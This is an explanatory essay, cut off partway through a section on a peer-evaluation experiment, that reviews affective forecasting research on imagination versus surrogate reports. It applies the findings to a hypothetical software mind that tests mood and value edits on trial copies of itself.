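# Surrogate reports versus imagination in affective forecasting, and what they imply about a trial copy's report on an edit

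## Two ways to predict a feeling: imagine it, or ask someone who has had it

An affective forecast is a prediction of how one will feel during or after a future event. People make these forecasts constantly. A graduate who takes a job in another city expects to like it there, and a patient who keeps putting off an operation expects the operation, or life after it, to be bad. Much of the research comes from two psychologists, Timothy Wilson of the University of Virginia and Daniel Gilbert of Harvard. Wilson and Gilbert (2003) argue in *Affective Forecasting*, a long review of the field, that people make many other predictions in order to work out how they will feel. For example, someone who wonders whether they will marry, or what a share price will do, mostly wants to know how happy the outcome will make them.

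People usually predict a feeling by imagining the event and noting how the imagined version feels, which psychologists also call simulation. The alternative is surrogation, which means finding someone who has already had the experience, called a surrogate, and using that person's report of how it felt as the prediction. In some experiments, the surrogate's report has predicted better than imagination did. How widely that result applies matters to patients choosing treatments that will change their bodies, and to philosophers who ask how anyone can choose an experience that will change what they care about. It would also matter to a mind that runs as software, which could alter a copy of itself and ask the copy what the alteration was like.

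### What a forecast predicts

Wilson and Gilbert divide an affective forecast into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad (its valence), which emotion it will be, how strong it will be, and how long it will last. A person can get some of these right and others wrong.

People can usually predict the valence of a feeling, meaning whether it will be good or bad. In one of Wilson and Gilbert's studies, college students competed with another student of the same sex for a hypothetical date, and the experimenters decided at random who won. Some students played and then rated their mood, while others only estimated how they would feel if they won or lost. Every forecaster expected to be in a better mood after winning, and the winners were in a better mood on average. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) states that there are no notable errors of valence to discuss.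 Wilson and Gilbert are a little more cautious, since someone who expects a first roller coaster ride to be thrilling may find it horrible.

People usually predict the right emotion too, though they can get it wrong for a tense social situation. Woodzicka and LaFrance, whose experiment Wilson and Gilbert describe, asked women how they would react if a job interviewer asked them sexually harassing questions. The women mostly predicted anger, but other women who went through a real interview with those questions mainly felt fear. Sixty-eight percent of the forecasters said they would refuse to answer at least one question, but nobody in the actual interview refused.

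Strength and duration are harder to predict, and it is also harder to tell afterwards which one a person got wrong. Suppose a win raises a football fan's mood 4 points above its usual level, and this boost halves every day, leaving 2 points a day later. Before the match, he predicted a boost of 4 points for that later moment. He may have expected a peak of 8 that halves in a day, or he may have predicted the peak correctly but expected no fading. A single rating the day after the match can't distinguish these mistakes. Wilson and Gilbert met this problem with real fans, who overestimated how happy they would be the day after their college team won. This is one reason they use a broad term, impact bias, for the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings. The fading itself is called adaptation, the return of feelings towards their usual level after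 a change.

### How to score a forecast

The basic procedure is to ask people to predict a feeling before an event, ask them to report it during or after the event on the same scale, and take the difference. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005), a short article with the same title as the earlier review, illustrates this with student housing. Shortly before a university assigned first-year students to houses by lottery, they predicted how happy they would be in each house a year later, from 1 (unhappy) to 7 (happy). Students assigned to undesirable houses had predicted an average of 3.43 and reported 5.37 a year later. Those assigned to desirable houses had predicted 5.96 and reported 5.45. The students expected the lottery to make a difference of about two and a half points, but it made a difference of less than a tenth of a point.

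In that study the same people made the forecast and later gave the rating, whereas in the dating game one group forecast and another had the experience. Because people are assigned to the two groups at random, a gap between the average forecast and the average rating reveals an error that people share, but it doesn't measure individual errors. If half of the forecasters guess two points too high and the other half two points too low, the averages match even though every forecast is wrong. That matters for surrogation, where a person uses a stranger's report to predict their own feeling.

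Asking the same people twice has a drawback, because an expectation can change the feeling it was meant to predict. Wilson and three colleagues showed people six cartoons, the first three fairly funny and the last three not. People with no expectations noticed the drop. People who had heard that earlier viewers found all six very funny rated the last three as highly as the first three, and hidden-camera footage showed them smiling more at the last three than people without that expectation did. A surrogate's rating creates the same kind of expectation, so anyone who wants to show that surrogates predict well has to rule out the possibility that hearing the rating made people's feelings match it.

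All of this rests on people's ratings of their own feelings. In an essay on Edge's *The Science of Happiness* page, Gilbert defends these ratings by comparing the psychologist to an optometrist, who also can only find out what a patient sees by asking. There is also some evidence that doesn't depend on ratings. In a version of the dating game, the experimenters offered everyone a herbal drug that was supposed to lift their mood. Forecasters chose the dose they would want if they lost, and people who had lost chose the dose they wanted at that moment. The forecasters asked for significantly more, so they overestimated their disappointment when choosing a dose as well as when rating their feelings.

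Researchers would most like people to rate a feeling while it lasts, because memory for feelings is poor. People who look back on a colonoscopy judge it by its worst moment and how it ended, and hardly at all by how long it took. In one study, many women recalled being in worse moods during their periods, but their own daily ratings over several weeks showed no such dip.

Two people who give the same rating may not feel the same thing. In *Stumbling on Happiness* (2006), Gilbert discusses Lori and Reba Schappell, conjoined twins who said they were happy and had no wish to live apart, and he asks what a rating of 8 from them would mean. Alfino's *Gilbert, Stumbling onto Happiness*, a set of university course notes on the book, describes two readings. In the first, which Gilbert calls language squishing, the twins feel what other people feel about a birthday cake but give the feeling a higher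 number because they have known a narrower range of pleasures. In the second, experience stretching, they use the numbers as everyone else does, but the cake feels different to them. We can't tell from the ratings alone which reading is right. A similar problem can arise within one person over time if there is a scale shift, a change in what the person means by a given point on a rating scale. Equal ratings before and after an event then need not mean equal feelings.

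### Imagination and surrogation

Imagining a future feeling takes three steps, according to Wilson and Gilbert, and each can go wrong. First, the forecaster brings the event to mind. A commuter can do this from memory, but a woman expecting her first child has to construct the scene, and she may imagine a calm delivery and then have 24 hours of labour and a Caesarean section. Next, the forecaster gauges their reaction to the scene, drawing on memories of similar occasions and general beliefs about what makes people happy. Last, the forecaster allows for anything affecting that reaction now that will be gone by the time of the event. Someone with a heavy cold who is deciding about a party next month needs to discount the effect of the cold. Event information, meaning a description of the event such as a brochure, a photograph or a personal profile, helps directly only with the first step.

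Surrogation skips all three. If a stranger just back from a cruise rates it 7 out of 10, the forecast is 7.

In the seventeenth century the French essayist François de La Rochefoucauld advised people, before they set their hearts on a thing, to "examine how happy those are who already possess it". Wilson and Gilbert quote the maxim in the summary of a US National Science Foundation grant, reproduced on Grantome, a database of research grants. Researchers had spent about ten years trying to help people imagine future events more accurately, but the attempts had either failed or worked only in narrow circumstances. Wilson and Gilbert therefore proposed that people rely on reports from someone who has already had the experience, instead of imagining it.

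Gilbert had already made that case to a general audience in *Stumbling on Happiness*. According to Actionable Books' summary, which quotes the passage, he describes three studies in which people lacked the information needed to imagine an event, so they had to rely on other people's reports, and their predictions were remarkably accurate. He concludes that people who want to know how a future situation will make them feel should find out how it feels to those who are already in it. Gilbert and colleagues (2009) later found, in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, that a stranger's rating of a speed date predicted a student's own enjoyment better than information about the date did. They found the same for a peer evaluation.

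In Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy* (2009), Gilbert says that someone who wants to know how much they will enjoy an experience is better off with another person's verdict "than knowing anything about the experience itself". That is a very broad claim to base on a five-minute date and a peer evaluation. The grant summary is more careful, and says one aim of the new studies is to find when surrogation will and will not improve a prediction.

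### Why a stranger's feelings might resemble one's own

Surrogation works only to the extent that the surrogate and the forecaster react alike. Gilbert thinks that people do react alike, far more than they suppose. He told the magazine writer Craig Lambert that a Martian looking at human beings could not tell them apart. In Lambert's *Pleasure by Proxy*, he grants that one person likes strawberry ice cream and another chocolate, but says that everybody likes ice cream more than gall-bladder surgery. He argues that markets exist because people largely like the same things. He also says that if two people picked at random ranked every possible human experience from best to worst, their lists would show "99 percent overlap".

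Nobody has made those lists, so the figure is a guess. Even if it is right, it may prove less than it seems to, because a ranking of every possible experience consists mostly of easy comparisons, such as a weekend in Paris against a blow to the head, and few people need advice about those. People tend to want advice when the options are close, such as two flavours or two careers, and that is where tastes differ most relative to what is at stake. The argument gives a good reason to expect a stranger's report to carry some information, but experiments have to settle how much it carries for a particular choice.

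Gilbert thinks people doubt that other people's reports are a good guide to their own feelings partly because everyone feels only their own feelings and has to infer everybody else's, which makes their own case look special. In *New Podcast Release*, Peter Singer reports a related observation that Gilbert made in a conversation with him and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. People now flock to other people's reviews of films and restaurants, and Gilbert thinks they choose better for it. But when deciding whether to marry, have children or take a job in Cincinnati, they feel that they are unlike everyone else and that other people's experience cannot tell them much.

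Gilbert admits that surrogation works poorly where reactions vary widely from person to person, as with a question like "What's your favorite number?", the example he gave Lambert. He thinks such cases are rare. The surrogate's experience also has to be recent, because people remember feelings poorly. It is useful to ask how happy people are now, but not very useful to ask how much they enjoyed something last year. Surrogation also requires someone who has already had the experience. Gilbert told Singer that whatever future a person is imagining, other people have surely been there already, which is true for marriage and Cincinnati.

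### Two edits and a trial copy

It would not be true of a change that nobody had ever undergone. An invented case involves a digital mind, which runs as software and so could copy itself and alter the copy directly. No such mind exists. This mind, the original, has spent years on a single research project that it may never finish. It cares about the project a great deal, and its usual mood is rather low.

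The original is considering two changes to itself. The first is a mood edit, a direct change to a mind's usual level or range of feeling. It would raise the original's usual mood without changing what it cares about. The second is a value edit, a direct change to what a mind cares about, and it would make the original care less about the research project. Nobody has had either edit, so the original has no one to ask. It could study a technical description of each edit and try to imagine life afterwards. It could also produce its own surrogate by copying itself, applying one of the edits to this trial copy, letting the copy live with the change for a month, and asking how it went. It would then do the same for the other edit with a fresh copy.

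Suppose the original would rate its last month 5 out of 10, while each trial copy rates its month 8 and recommends the edit.

A trial copy is in some ways a better surrogate than any human being has had. Until the moment of the edit it had the original's memories, tastes and habits of rating, so Gilbert's assumption that people are much alike is hardly needed, and its report is fresh. Still, the experiments dealt with people, so any conclusion about copies is an inference. An edit also differs from a cruise because it changes the mind that gives the rating, whereas a passenger judges the cruise with more or less the feelings and values she had when she boarded.

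The original has to decide how well the copy's rating of 8 predicts what the original would feel after the same edit, and whether a good report is a reason to go ahead with the edit.

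## Studies that check forecasts against later feelings

Asking a surrogate makes most sense if imagination is a poor guide to later feelings. Psychologists' estimates of how poor it is range from a large error that people never seem to correct to almost no error. Much of the disagreement concerns which feeling the researcher asks about, and when.

Much of the early evidence came from *Immune Neglect* (1998), in which Gilbert, Wilson and three colleagues reported six studies of unwelcome events. In one, people who had never gone through a break-up predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and the researchers compared their answers with the happiness of people who had gone through one. According to OpenJDM, a teaching site on judgement and decision-making, the first group expected to be significantly less happy than the second group was. In other studies, untenured professors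 overestimated how unhappy they would be five years after failing to get tenure, and voters overestimated how much their candidate's victory or defeat would affect them.

Because breakups weren't randomly assigned, people whose relationships ended may have cared less for their partners than people whose relationships lasted. They would then have had less to recover from, and some of the gap would come from that difference rather than from a forecasting error. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) later calculated an effect size for each of the six studies by dividing the gap between the average forecast and the average rating by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Five of the studies fall between 0.46 and 1.06, and the other, at -0.10, shows no overestimate.

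The housing lottery that Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert studied in 2003 avoids the problem with the break-ups, because chance decided who lived where. Levine and colleagues estimated a large effect, about 1.0, in both of that paper's studies. Students in undesirable houses had underestimated their later happiness by nearly two points, while students in desirable ones had overestimated theirs by only half a point. Perhaps people misjudge bad events more than good ones, but part of the difference may come from the scale. Most students rated their happiness at about 5.4 out of 7 wherever they lived, which left more room for forecasts to be too low than too high.

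Wilson and four colleagues reported in a 2000 paper that football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their general happiness in the following days. Levine and colleagues calculated effects of 0.71 and 1.10. Wilson's paper also tested an explanation for the overestimates.

### Why forecasts go wrong

When fans imagine the days after a big game, they think about the game and leave out the work deadlines, car repairs and visits from friends that will also take up their attention. Psychologists call this focalism. Wilson and his colleagues found that fans overestimated how much they would think about the result, and that this largely went along with the overestimate of how they would feel. Because that correlation could have other causes, the researchers also had some students fill in a detailed diary, before making a forecast, of the time they would spend on classes, friends,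 meals and other activities in the days after the game. Their forecasts became more moderate. The exercise reduced the error but didn't remove it, so focalism is one cause among several.

Another cause applies to bad events in particular. People defend themselves against distress by rationalising what has happened, and Gilbert and Wilson call these defences the psychological immune system. The defences work mostly outside awareness, so people leave them out of their forecasts, an oversight known as immune neglect. To test this, the researchers varied how easily people could explain a disappointment away. In one experiment, participants failed to get a desirable job. Some had faced a single capricious interviewer and others a whole team, whose verdict was harder to dismiss. Ten minutes later, those who had faced the single interviewer were less upset. In another experiment, people minded a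 bad personality report less when it came from a computer than when it came from a clinician. Forecasters failed to anticipate either difference.

These experiments show more than a gap between forecast and feeling. If people had only exaggerated everything by the same amount, their forecasts would still have differed between one interviewer and three. The forecasts didn't differ, so people were missing something specific about how they would react.

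Immune neglect can also lead people to choose badly. Wilson and Gilbert's 2005 article describes shoppers who pay more at a shop that accepts returns, although they would end up more satisfied with a sweater they could not take back, because they would have more reason to work at liking it. It also describes a bet with even chances of winning $5 and losing $3. The bet gains a dollar on average, but most people refused it. They expected the loss to affect their feelings more than the win, but the losers were no more unhappy than the winners were happy.

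Feelings also fade when there is nothing to defend against. According to Wilson and Gilbert, people attend to important events they don't understand, react to them, look for an explanation, and then adapt as the explanation makes the event seem ordinary. A student with an unexpected A is overjoyed until she works out why she got it. People don't foresee this adaptation because the explaining is quick and mostly unconscious. In the experiment behind this idea, students in a library unexpectedly received a card with a dollar coin attached. The text on some cards made the reason for the gift easy to understand, and on others it made the reason hard to understand. Five minutes later, the students with the puzzling card were in a better mood than the others, although forecasters had predicted the reverse.

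That last result is unusual because people got the direction of the difference wrong, not just its size, as in the housing lottery. Anyone who chose between the two cards based on the forecast would have chosen the less pleasant one.

The remaining cause, projecting one's present state onto the future, can make forecasts too low. Shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week, and heroin users who have just injected underestimate how much they will crave the drug once they are without it. People also underestimate feelings when the forecast leaves out something vivid. Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, mention the smell of baking cookies, and conversations with strangers, which people enjoy more than they expect because they make an effort to come across well. The Happier Lives Institute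 review also lists future anhedonia, the belief that a feeling will be weaker in the future than it would be now. Because forecasts can be too low as well as too high, no single correction, such as halving every forecast, would fix them all.

### Why people do not learn from the error

People recover from disappointments faster than they predict. Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010) argued that people fail to notice this, even after many disappointments, because they misremember their predictions. In studies of a Super Bowl defeat, a presidential election, an important purchase and other events, people mispredicted their feelings and later recalled predictions closer to what they had felt than the ones they had made. They seem to reconstruct the forecast from how they feel when asked to recall it.

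Suppose a fan predicts a mood of 2 out of 9 after a defeat and then feels 5. If he recalls having predicted 4, he thinks he was off by one point instead of three and has little reason to predict differently next season. Meyvis and colleagues found that people with larger recall errors adjusted their later forecasts less, and that reminding people of what they had predicted helped them learn. Advice to trust one's own track record has the same problem, because people remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were.

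Expectations can keep shaping behaviour after experience has contradicted them. *The hedonic expectancy gap*, a 2026 paper on why people fail to start healthy habits, cites evidence that a biased expectation can predict what someone does next more strongly than their actual feelings do. Someone who expects exercise to be miserable may keep avoiding it after several sessions that were fine. A digital mind could store its forecasts word for word, so it need not face this obstacle to learning, though this is an inference and assumes the mind would consult the record.

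### The dispute over the question

Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate something, but object to how researchers measure it. In a typical study, people imagine an event, such as losing an election, and predict how happy they will feel in general some time afterwards. Later they report how happy they feel in general, without anyone mentioning the election. Levine and colleagues suspect that people interpret the two questions differently. Someone who has just imagined a defeat takes "how happy will you feel?" to mean how happy they will feel about the defeat. Later, with nothing to remind them of it, they answer about their life as a whole.

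People's feelings about an event can differ greatly from their day-to-day moods. In a study that Levine and colleagues cite, people kept electronic diaries of their moods for several days, a few months before and again a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their day-to-day moods did not differ between the two periods. Yet when the researchers asked how they felt about the attacks, they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger.

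Levine and colleagues tested their suspicion on 394 students around the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, the students imagined that Barack Obama had won and predicted their happiness on a scale from 1 to 9. Half predicted how happy they would feel in general, and half how happy they would feel about Obama's victory. The wording made no difference to their predictions. Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 in general and 7.50 about the victory, and John McCain's supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06. One to three days after Obama won, the researchers again assigned the students at random to rate their happiness either in general or about the result. Those who rated their happiness in general showed the familiar impact bias, with an effect size of 0.48 for Obama's supporters and a very large 1.44 for McCain's. Among those who rated their happiness about the result, McCain's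 supporters were as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than predicted.

This is a clean experiment because only the wording of the later question differed, but it is less clear what the specific question measures. Asking people how happy they are about Obama's victory is close to asking what they think of Obama, and opinions of a candidate hardly change in three weeks. To guard against this, Levine and colleagues told students to report the emotion they felt at that moment, but some may have reported an opinion anyway.

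The researchers next put the general question to 99 other students and asked what they had taken it to mean, offering two pairs of possible readings. Most misread it, with 75 per cent in the first pair and 81 per cent in the second choosing a reading about the election result over the intended one about overall mood. But in the first pair, the students who read it as intended still predicted a happiness of 7.04, against 7.74 for those who misread it, so misreading added less than a point.

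Misreading the question might also be a symptom of focalism, since a person who can think only of the election will take every question to be about it. To separate the two explanations, Levine and colleagues asked psychology students to forecast their feelings about an exam grade. Some got only the usual general question. Others were first asked how happy they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, which made them unlikely to take the general question that followed to be about the grade too. Most students then got a lower grade than they expected. Those asked only the general question had predicted a happiness of 4.42 for that case and reported 6.36. Those asked the extra questions had predicted 5.40 and reported 6.03, so their error was 0.63 points instead of 1.94. When students both forecast and reported their feelings about the grade itself, they made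 no significant error.

The extra questions improved the forecasts, but perhaps not by clearing up a misunderstanding. In a follow-up with 163 students, the same two questions raised the average forecast for a poor grade from 3.48 to 4.94. Levine and colleagues estimated the part of that rise that came from students reading the question correctly at 0.14, which looks like about a tenth of the total. Either the multiple-choice items measured people's readings badly or the questions worked mainly in some other way. Asking someone whether a grade will affect their overall mood may prompt the thought that it mostly won't, which would quickly correct focalism.

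Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies, which had 9,870 participants in total. The overall effect was 0.55, a medium-sized overestimate. They grouped the studies by what researchers asked about the actual feeling and when they asked it. When researchers asked about feelings in general after a delay, the effect was 0.80. When they asked the same thing immediately after the event, while people were presumably still thinking about it, the effect was 0.16. For feelings about the event itself, the effect was -0.01 immediately afterwards and 0.37 after a delay. Only the 0.80 effect differed reliably from zero, so Levine and colleagues concluded that people predict their feelings about an event fairly accurately, even after a delay.

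The figure of 0.37 doesn't support that conclusion well. It comes from only seven studies, and its confidence interval runs from -0.04 to 0.78, so the true effect could be zero or large. In five of the seven, people overestimated their feelings by 0.58 or more, and in the other two they underestimated them. With results this mixed, the average is a poor guide to what a typical forecaster does. Levine and colleagues note that few studies had asked a specific question after a delay.

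Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 with *The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well*, and Levine and colleagues answered with *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*. The two sides had moved closer than the tone of the exchange implies. Levine and colleagues disputed only that people overestimate how strongly they will feel about an event when they think of it, not that people overestimate how much it will change their general happiness.

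Which error matters depends on the decision. For a concert or a visit to the dentist, the feeling during the event matters most, and the evidence that people forecast it accurately is fairly good. Someone choosing a house, a career or a marriage partner wants to know how life will go on an ordinary day, and there the original finding still holds, though the effect is somewhat smaller than it first appeared.

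### Wrong in size, right in order

In a 2012 meta-analysis, Mathieu and Gosling distinguished absolute accuracy, which is how close forecasts come to the later ratings, from relative accuracy, which is whether the people who forecast the highest ratings go on to give the highest ratings. A forecast can be wrong in one sense and useful in the other. An invented example with four students and a scale from 1 to 9 shows how much the two can differ.

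| | Student A | Student B | Student C | Student D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts, first method | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Forecasts, second method | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Later feeling | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4.5 |

The first method overshoots by three points for every student but puts the students in exactly the right order, a correlation of 1. The second method has no average error but puts them in exactly the wrong order, a correlation of -1. A researcher who compared only the averages would prefer the second method, but anyone who knew about the overshoot would prefer the first, because subtracting three points would make its forecasts perfect.

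The two kinds of accuracy fit together in a formula. If $\bar f$ and $\bar y$ are the average forecast and the average later feeling, $s_f$ and $s_y$ their standard deviations, and $r$ the correlation between them, then

$$\text{average squared error} = (\bar f-\bar y)^2 + (s_f-s_y)^2 + 2 s_f s_y(1-r).$$

The impact bias, as most researchers measure it, appears only in the first term. The second term is large when forecasts vary much more or much less than feelings do, and the last term is large when forecasts rank people in the wrong order. In the table, the first method has an average squared error of 9, all from the first term, and the second method has one of 5, all from the last.

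In a meta-analysis, Mathieu and Gosling found that forecasts are generally poor in absolute terms and better in relative terms. Even the relative accuracy was low, since Levine and colleagues report that the average correlation in the meta-analysis was 0.28, across 16 studies. The square of that correlation, about 8 per cent, is the share of the variation between people's later feelings that their forecasts account for.

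In the 2008 election study, the correlation between forecasts and later feelings was 0.89 when students rated their feelings about the result and 0.30 when they rated their feelings in general. The 0.89 overstates how well students forecast, because it pools Obama's supporters with McCain's, and anyone who knew which candidate a student preferred could have guessed most of the difference in feelings between the two groups without asking for a forecast. In the exam study, where nearly everyone wanted the same thing, the correlation for feelings about the grade was 0.31. Levine and colleagues suggest that it was low partly because "a lower grade than expected" covered everything from a slight disappointment to a fail.

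A correlation across people also measures how well forecasts predict which students will be happiest after the same event. Few decision-makers need to know that. A student wants to know which of several events will make them happiest, and could predict this well even if the correlation across students were weak, or badly even if it were strong.

### Intensity, frequency and mood

Later studies took up Levine's point by asking about several features of a feeling. Lench and colleagues distinguish how intense an emotion about an event is, how often it comes back, and how the event affects overall mood. They expected people to predict intensity best, because people attend to the same central facts when they imagine an event as when they think about it later. How often the event will come to mind depends on everything else that happens that week, which nobody can foresee.

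In one of their field studies, 643 students forecast their reactions to a midterm grade two weeks before the exam, then reported their actual reactions two days after getting the grade. On nine-point scales, they overestimated the intensity of their feelings about the grade by 0.36 points, the frequency of those feelings by 1.16 and the grade's effect on their mood by 0.55. The old general question, which the researchers included for comparison, produced an error of 2.02. Students who overestimated how often they would think about the grade also tended to overestimate how often they would have feelings about it. This link was about three times as strong as the corresponding link for intensity, as one would expect if focalism mainly distorts forecasts of frequency.

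The mood figure needs some care because students predicted how much the grade would affect their mood and later judged how much it had, so the later answer was itself an opinion about cause and effect. Lench and colleagues used a better measure in their study of the 2016 US presidential election, where 706 people estimated what share of the day they would spend in a happy, angry or scared mood if Donald Trump won. Their forecasts of intensity were almost exactly right, with an average error of 0.04. They overestimated the frequency of their feelings about the result by about 14 percentage points of the day. They also overestimated how long they would spend in the mood they predicted, by about 8 points in the week of the election and about 18 points three weeks later, because they had not allowed for adapting to the result. The study included only people who wanted one candidate and not the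 other, leaving out 313 who disliked both, so the result applies to people with a clear preference.

Lench and colleagues also ran laboratory experiments on the causes of forecasting errors. People misjudged how intense their feelings would be when the event came to seem more or less important than before, and misjudged how frequent those feelings would be when they thought about the event more or less often than they had expected.

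Carlson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Using emotion to guide decisions*, measured individual errors as well as the average one. They followed 178 medical students through Match Day, when graduates in the United States learn which hospital programme will train them for the next three to seven years. The students' predictions of how intense their happiness would be in the following week averaged 7.64 out of 9, and the actual intensity averaged 7.53. But individual students were off by an average of 0.89, in either direction. The individual errors were larger for frequency, at 1.12, and for the share of the day spent in a happy mood, at 1.62, though the last figure is from a slightly longer scale. Students who matched with a programme they had ranked lower made bigger errors on all three measures. Since 95 per cent saw their match as good news, the study mostly tested forecasts about good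 news, which are the easier kind.

Carlson and colleagues found the same order of accuracy among 309 student voters in the 2020 election. They also asked people how they made decisions about careers, universities, votes and travel. People said they relied more on how intensely they expected to feel than on how often or for how long. Carlson and colleagues take this as good news, since people rely on what they predict best. But they also report that life satisfaction depends more on how often people feel happy than on how intensely, so people base large decisions on a feature of emotion that matters less for it.

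Forecast accuracy may also depend on which emotion people are asked about. Patel and Urry, in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024), reviewed recent studies and found that most researchers ask about specific emotions, such as anger or excitement, then average the answers into one positive and one negative score. Very few had studied quiet emotions like contentment. Nobody knows whether forecasts of single emotions are more accurate than forecasts of the averages, and Patel and Urry call for a new meta-analysis to find out.

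Elections and Match Day are rare, and most forecasts are about the next day. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) asked 209 people each evening for a week how they would feel the next day, then prompted them nine times a day to rate their current feelings from 0 to 100. People overestimated their positive feelings by about 3 points and their negative feelings by about 6. They overestimated excitement and enthusiasm but predicted relaxation and peacefulness about right, which supports Patel and Urry's worry that a single average hides differences. In a second study, 69 people named each morning the thing they were least looking forward to. In the evening they reported that it had been slightly less unpleasant than they expected, by 0.16 points on a five-point scale.

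Moeck and colleagues conclude that people are reasonably accurate in daily life, which is fair for the averages. Their design also comes closer than most to the question a decision-maker has, because it compares one person's days with each other. When someone forecast a better day than usual, the day tended to be better, but by much less than they expected. On average, for every 10 points by which a forecast rose above a person's normal level of positive feeling, ratings during the day rose by about 2.6. Forecasts were more useful for specific unpleasant events than for whole days, probably because a person who dreads a particular meeting knows what they are predicting.

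Moeck and colleagues also asked people each evening how the day had been. People's forecasts overestimated their negative feelings compared with ratings made during the day, but not compared with these evening summaries. Over the whole week, people overestimated their negative feelings by 16 points against the momentary ratings and by 8 points against their own summary of the week. Moeck and colleagues suggest that forecasts and recollections agree because both draw on memory, which has its own biases. Agreement between a forecast and a memory is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Similarly, a surrogate who looks back on an experience may confirm what an imaginer expected only because they share the same beliefs about what such experiences are like.

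### What a rival to imagination has to beat

In Levine and colleagues' exam study, some students got worse grades than they expected, some got the grades they expected, and some got better ones. Among those who answered the usual question, students with worse grades had predicted a happiness of 4.42, but their happiness in general a few days later was 6.36. Students with the expected grades had predicted 7.81 and were at 6.45, and those with better grades had predicted 8.27 and were at 6.55. Students would probably have been more accurate if they had ignored the grade and predicted their happiness in an ordinary week.

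This makes it easy for a surrogate's report to beat imagination, for a reason that has little to do with the surrogate's experience. Someone who had recently got a disappointing grade would have reported about 6.4 and looked like an excellent guide, but so would someone who had got a good grade or hadn't taken the exam. To show that a forecaster can learn anything about the event from a surrogate's experience, an experiment has to compare the surrogate's report with the forecaster's usual mood as well as with imagination.

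When people imagine how they will feel about the event itself, their predictions have little average error, so a surrogate has to do better for individuals. The medical students predicted their own happiness to within 0.9 of a point on a nine-point scale, and they knew which programmes they wanted and why. A stranger who had been through Match Day would know what the week was like but not which programmes a student wanted or why, and the stranger's single rating would also reflect the stranger's own peculiarities.

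The comparison is also fair only if the forecaster, the surrogate and the forecaster's later self all answer the same question about the same period. If copies are like people in this respect, the original would learn something different by asking its trial copy how it felt about the mood edit than by asking how the month had been. The copy might be delighted with the edit whenever it thought about it but seldom think about it. The rating of 8 was for the month, so the original would have to compare it with its own forecast for a month, not with how it imagines feeling on the day it first notices the change.

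## Experiments that set a surrogate's report against imagination

Only a handful of experiments have compared a surrogate's report with imagination and then checked both against what people went on to feel. Gilbert, Wilson, Matthew Killingsworth and Rebecca Eyre published the two best known together in *Science* in March 2009. In each, some participants used information about an event to predict how it would make them feel, while others used a stranger's rating. All of them then went through the event.

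### Five-minute dates

Thirty-three female undergraduates each had a five-minute speed date with one of eight male students and predicted beforehand how much they would enjoy it. Some of the women first saw event information, which Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009) lists as a photograph of the man and a short profile with his name, age, height, home town, and favourite film, sport, book, song, food and college class. The others learned only how much another female undergraduate had enjoyed her date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. After each forecast, the researchers gave the woman the other information, so that, as National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* explains, everyone went into the date knowing the same things. Afterwards each woman rated the date on the same scale.

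On average, women who forecast from the stranger's rating missed their own later ratings by 49 per cent less than women who forecast from the photograph and profile. This is a relative figure, so it would be the same whether the error fell from 40 points to about 20 or from 10 to about 5. Lambert tells readers that asking a stranger makes them 30 to 60 per cent more likely to predict their experience accurately, but the researchers measured how far off the forecasts were, not how often they were right.

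Gilbert and his co-authors report 25 participants, although 33 women went on dates. The other eight were probably the surrogates, one for each of the eight men. The first woman to meet each man had no earlier rating to read, so she could supply a rating but could not take part in the comparison. The Harvard Crimson's *Psych Study Investigates Predictors of Happiness* is consistent with this, as it describes the surrogates as women who had just "dated" the same man. The published total for the second experiment also leaves out the students who supplied the ratings. Some of the eight women could have dropped out for other reasons, but then it would be a coincidence that their number matches the number of men.

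The twenty-five women were in two groups of about a dozen, with about three women for each man. One unusually charming man, or one surrogate with odd taste, could shift the averages a good deal. Small studies that find a clear difference also tend to overestimate it, because only a large observed difference stands out in a small sample. The halving is some evidence that the rating helped, but it is a poor estimate of how much.

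Gilbert thinks it unlikely that the men misled the women who relied on their profiles by flattering themselves. Exaggerated profiles would have made these women expect too much, but they had a better time than they had imagined.

If women generally underestimate how much they will enjoy speed dates, almost any earlier rating would have made their predictions more accurate, even a rating of a different man. The experiment had no group of women who saw a rating of a different man, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from learning about the man and how much from learning about speed dates in general. Learning that speed dates are usually fun would help a woman predict how much she will enjoy the next one, but it wouldn't help her choose between two men.

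Another objection is that the photograph and profile gave forecasters very little to base their imagination on. A man's height and favourite book are almost no help in predicting whether a five-minute conversation will go well, whereas the rating summarises exactly what the forecaster has to predict. A minute of video might have produced more accurate forecasts than either the profile or the rating.

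After their dates, 75 per cent of the women believed that the photograph and profile would have let them predict that date more accurately than the rating, and 84 per cent believed the same about a future date with a different man. They had seen both kinds of information by then, so they were judging the actual profile rather than imagining a fuller one. This shows that people overrate a thin profile, but not that a rating would beat a rich description, because the experiment didn't include one.

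The Harvard Gazette also reports that both groups strongly preferred to have the profile and photograph for their next date. This preference is more reasonable than it sounds, because each woman knew only her own forecast and could not see whether women given the other kind of information had done better or worse. She may also have wanted to know something about the next man for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

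### A verdict from a peer

In the second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story that they believed another student would use to classify them as one of three personality types. Type A was positive, type B neutral and type C negative. The description of type C included the claim that such people's long-term relationships usually end because the partner has found someone more suitable.

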